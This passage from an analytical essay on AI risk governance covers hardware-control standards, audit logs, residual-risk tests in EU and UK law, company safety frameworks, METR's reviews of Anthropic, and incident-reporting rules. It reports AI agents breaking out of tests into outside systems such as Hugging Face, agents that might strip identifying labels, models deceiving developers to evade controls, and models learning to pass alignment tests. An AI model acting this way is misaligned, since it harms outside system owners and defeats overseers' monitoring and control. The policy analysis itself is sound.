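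*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which profiles nine models, warns against relying on a model's average attitude to risk if it avoids risk in some fields and seeks it in others. Even a model that is the most cautious of six in every field can be bolder in some fields than in others. A company should therefore test an agent on the kind of work it will do.

### AI agents that operate physical equipment

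Developers can also build limits into the software that connects an agent to a machine. On August 27, 2026, Anthropic released a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, which Forlini (2026) describes as the company's first move into "physical AI". The standard gives agents a common way to operate devices such as microscopes and robotic arms, and works with other companies' models.

Each device has a driver, a program that translates simple commands such as "set temperature". According to Anthropic, the driver also produces a file for the agent that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. An enforced limit is more reliable than an instruction because a heater that cannot go above 80 degrees is still limited when the agent loses track of what its user said. But users supply some of the information, and an agent wrongly told that a 20-kilogram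 arm weighs two kilograms might move it dangerously.

Early tests show why experts still have to supervise. At the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that foam in the samples, not a software bug, was causing errors. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, an agent developed a controller that restores a laser's frequency without human help 99.3% of the time, failing about once in 143 attempts. In a laboratory, such a failure mainly causes delay, but the same failure rate would be far too high for a valve that keeps toxic vapour away from nearby homes.

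Agents can also save a series of commands as a script and run it without reasoning at every step. This is faster, but it leaves the agent fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong.

Anthropic reports that the standard cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Laboratories will probably automate more tasks as a result, so accidents could increase even if each task becomes safer. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) points to open questions about permissions and monitoring. Anthropic is still building safety evaluations with its partners and plans to publish what it learns when it makes the standard open source.

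### Records that let victims trace the cause

When these safeguards fail, an injured person needs to find out why. For the tank robot, the contractor could keep the photographs, the model version, the commands it sent and the name of whoever approved the refill. A resident's expert could then see whether the model had misread a clear photograph or the contractor had accepted a blurred one. The resident might have a claim against the robot's maker in the first case and against the contractor in the second.

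*HACP*, a draft protocol for agents that control physical hardware, includes auditing as a basic function. It sends an agent's operations through a single interface, which should make it easier to keep a complete log. But the log helps a victim only if they can get it, and the company that runs the equipment may hold the only copy.

Machine data may not be enough either. In the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, investigators could trace the car's changing classifications to a tenth of a second and knew it sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. But Clatterbuck and colleagues recount a dispute over what the company had told its safety driver. She said she was only listening to a television show and was looking at a work phone because she understood that she had to monitor a messaging channel. Uber said she was meant to do so only when not driving. She also believed that an automatic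 braking system was on. A dated record of her instructions and the car's settings could have helped show how much of the blame belonged to the company.

Keeping such records also reduces other people's privacy, because a robot's camera films passers-by and an agent's log may contain private messages. An independent body could hold a sealed copy and open it only after an accident, which would protect privacy and stop the company from deleting evidence against itself.

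Victims of a software agent must first find out whose agent it was. Hugging Face initially reported an attack of unknown origin, and OpenAI's internal logs were no help to Hugging Face until OpenAI linked the attack to its own agent. Developers could attach an identifier to their agents' network traffic so that outsiders could report an intrusion to the right company. The network would have to add the identifier, because an agent that can break out of a test might also remove a label it controls.

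## Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable

Even with good limits and records, the tank robot leaves some danger to the neighbours, and somebody has to decide whether to send it in. If nobody at the company discusses this, the manager who signs the work order makes the decision by signing. The decision usually falls to whoever can start the work, and that person or company often benefits from it.

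AI companies decide for themselves whether the remaining risk from their models is acceptable. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI announced a pause in some of its own work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that OpenAI's internal policy committed it to a pause once a model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and that the company had decided an unreleased model, Astra, did so. OpenAI had written that policy, judged when it applied and was already rewriting it. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts lasted would depend partly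 on market pressure.

### The European test

Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires measures to ensure that a high-risk system's residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The phrase doesn't specify who judges the risk or to whom it must be acceptable. The provider must take these measures, so if the tank robot counted as high-risk, its maker would decide how much danger is acceptable for people living beside tanks the maker has never seen.

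The provider would have to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", then add controls and give users information and training. According to the Act's preamble, providers should involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant", so the provider also decides whether to consult them. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, the provider also certifies its own compliance.

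None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts, as The National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The British test

British law gives the decision-maker less freedom. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect their staff and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators describe this as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

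Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a leak that would kill ten of the 200 residents near the tank. A second inspection would halve that chance and so prevent 0.005 deaths a year on average. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the inspection is worth £10,000 a year. If it cost £20,000 a year, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under the British test the company would probably still have to pay, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. It could refuse if the inspection cost £1 million a year.

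The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also suggests upper and lower limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. Each resident's risk from the tank is 1 in 20,000, which is between the two limits for the public, so the company has to keep looking for reasonable precautions.

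Under the British test, too, the company makes the first judgement. But in a prosecution it has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, and HSE does not accept a shortage of money as an excuse. The British test therefore protects the residents better than the European one, although nobody has to ask them whether they accept the risk. The test covers only health and safety, so it does not help someone whose files an AI agent has copied.

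### Limited, justified and open to revision

A risk can pass either test and still fall unfairly on one group. Van Lier and colleagues argue that a residual risk is acceptable only if it is also limited, justified and open to revision, and that it isn't enough that nobody can remove it.

A risk is limited only if there are credible bounds on the harm the system can do. The assessment has to cover the probability and severity of harm, how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, whether anyone can reverse the effects, and whether several small risks could add up. A frequent fault may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair, but the risk of an irreversible catastrophe isn't acceptable just because it is unlikely. The inspection contractor could meet this condition by giving the robot no control over valves and insisting on the water test.

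Whether the remaining risk is justified depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation. A community may put up with a technology only because it lacks information or alternatives, so the absence of protest is weak evidence that it accepts the risk. The contractor would have to explain publicly why the residents should face this danger and how it would pay them if the tank leaked. A contractor with few assets and little insurance would struggle to do so, even if its robots rarely failed.

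The third condition requires someone to reassess the risk when circumstances change. Van Lier and colleagues give the example of playground equipment that now burns children because summers have become hotter. The contractor would have to reassess the robot after a software update or after new houses go up nearby. The contractor would also need another way to inspect the tank, since it could hardly withdraw a robot it depended on entirely.

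Under their framework, a group of experts would use the developer's documents to list the ways a robot might fail in a particular setting. The group could accept the risk, reject it or ask for improvements first. Its members might include regulators, practitioners, social scientists and "other stakeholders". Residents could join as other stakeholders, but the framework does not guarantee them a seat or a vote.

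In a later stage, people connected with an organisation such as a museum or hospital would decide through controlled trial and error what its robot may learn. That suits a museum better than a chemical plant, where many of the people at risk live off-site. They would be subjects of what van Lier and colleagues call a social experiment, but would not belong to the organisation running it. The framework also leaves open who would oversee each stage and how it would apply to agents based on language models.

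### Companies that judge their own safety

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, leaves the decision about residual risk to OpenAI. The company has to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what might invalidate those reasons, a requirement close to van Lier and colleagues' third condition. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for advice. The document concentrates on severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, and the break-in at Hugging Face may have fallen well short of that.

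Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

OpenAI also wants to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November the company required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company could also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

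A written argument gives reviewers specific claims to challenge. If a safety case for a hacking test had claimed that agents could not reach the internet, the warnings OpenAI received in May would have contradicted it. But this only helps if someone is willing to reject the safety case. After 167 people died in the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to have the regulator accept their safety cases before operating. No American regulator has similar power over AI model training.

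### What outside reviewers can see and stop

Outside reviewers have less reason to favour going ahead, but they depend on the company for access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the non-profit evaluator METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. They relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After they saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, its monitoring looked weaker to them than it had from the public evidence.

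Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. On October 15, it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of the six-member team's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

The evaluators had fuller access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but they faced a different restriction, on what they could publish. Anthropic let them publish their main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's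 Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders therefore know that the evaluators and the company may disagree about whether the models had crossed the threshold, but they cannot fully check who is right.

| Reviewer | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
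| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Internal evidence | Nothing by itself, because leaders can reject its advice |
| METR in its October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Nothing |
| METR in its November assessment | Extensive unpublished data | Nothing |
| HSE inspectors in British workplaces | Premises, staff and records | Work that risks serious injury |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Some of METR's staff also have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison is weak because a bank cannot send its supervisor away.

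Reviewers without formal power can still bring problems to light. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered its January break-in while collecting records to share with METR. METR (2026) had also published a finding in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. Customers, journalists and regulators can use such a finding even if the evaluator can do nothing more.

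Deciding what reviewers should check is harder. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Good results on alignment tests may only mean that a model has learned to pass them. Containment is easier to check, since auditors can test whether an environment is sealed and whether an alarm reaches somebody who can stop the run. These checks would have directly helped the companies that agents broke into in 2026.

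The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, should bring in more reviewers. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), but minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. The first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what standards the companies should meet. Anthropic says an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates, but an auditor with one large AI client could easily depend on that client.

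### Who has to be told when something goes wrong

Reviewers and regulators can revise a judgement only if they hear about failures. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

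California's definition mostly covers death, bodily injury and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that copies data and leaves an outsider to pay for repairs may not qualify. The 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident, and Anthropic did not discover the January break-in until August.

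On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, President Trump's AI task force declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy all harm, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The task force did not specify whether companies must tell the government, the public or the victim, or what would happen to a company that failed to comply. Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough to enforce such demands.

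Victims can easily never be told about an incident. California's incident reports go to the state, which does not have to release them under its public records law. OpenAI promises to send reportable incidents to the authorities, and otherwise considers whether contacting anyone else is "advisable". Data breach laws require companies to warn people whose personal information has leaked, but that duty generally falls on the company that held the data. That company may not know about the break-in, as happened in two of Anthropic's incidents.

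This gap would close if developers had a direct duty to tell a system's owner within a day or two of learning that their agent had entered it. OpenAI told Hugging Face the day after it traced the intrusion to its own agents, so the deadline is realistic once a company knows what happened. Finding the owner can take longer, but a developer could report what it knows and add details later. The notice doesn't need to reveal how the model works, so commercial secrecy is a poor reason to delay it.

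### Giving exposed people a part in the decision

Prompt notice lets victims limit the damage, but only after someone else has accepted the risk for them. Drawing on expert workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) called in *Assured Autonomy* for people to help specify, assess and govern autonomous systems. They expected these systems to affect groups differently. They warned that very strict requirements could hold back useful technology, while weak ones would endanger the public. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in ineffective rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

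The earlier tank figures show roughly how much harm delay can do. For 100 jobs a year, inspection by hand causes 0.011 expected deaths and inspection by robot 0.003. If consulting the residents holds up the robots for six months, the delay causes 0.004 expected deaths. Suppose the residents then persuade the company to test every tank with water, which halves the expected deaths among bystanders from 0.002 to 0.001 a year. That reduction takes four years to make up for the delay.

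Only the workers are worse off during a delay, because they keep climbing into the tanks. The residents are slightly safer in the meantime, since a human inspector misses fewer faults. If the residents had a veto, they could protect themselves by leaving the workers in danger, much as the company could protect its workers by putting the residents at greater risk. Both groups therefore need a say, but neither should have the final one. The company can also avoid much of the delay by consulting people while engineers are still building the robot.

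Representatives without a veto could still influence the decision. They could see the safety case, question the company's experts, get written reasons when the company rejected their advice and ask a regulator to intervene. For a tank, the residents and workers could choose their representatives themselves. An AI agent on the internet might harm almost anyone with a server, so there is no defined group to choose representatives from.

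Public bodies could decide instead. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, proposes stronger public institutions that would evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. Voters can at least remove a government, but a public body can have its own reasons to go ahead. AISI, a government institute, accepted the risk to software maintainers in its own tests.

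Organisations that run widely used online services could represent some of the people whom public bodies overlook. Anthropic is in early discussions with several possible evaluators, including Hugging Face, which knows from its own repairs how a developer's mistake can harm an outsider. Hugging Face could not represent every small business or private user, and an evaluator's contract might prevent it from telling them what it found.
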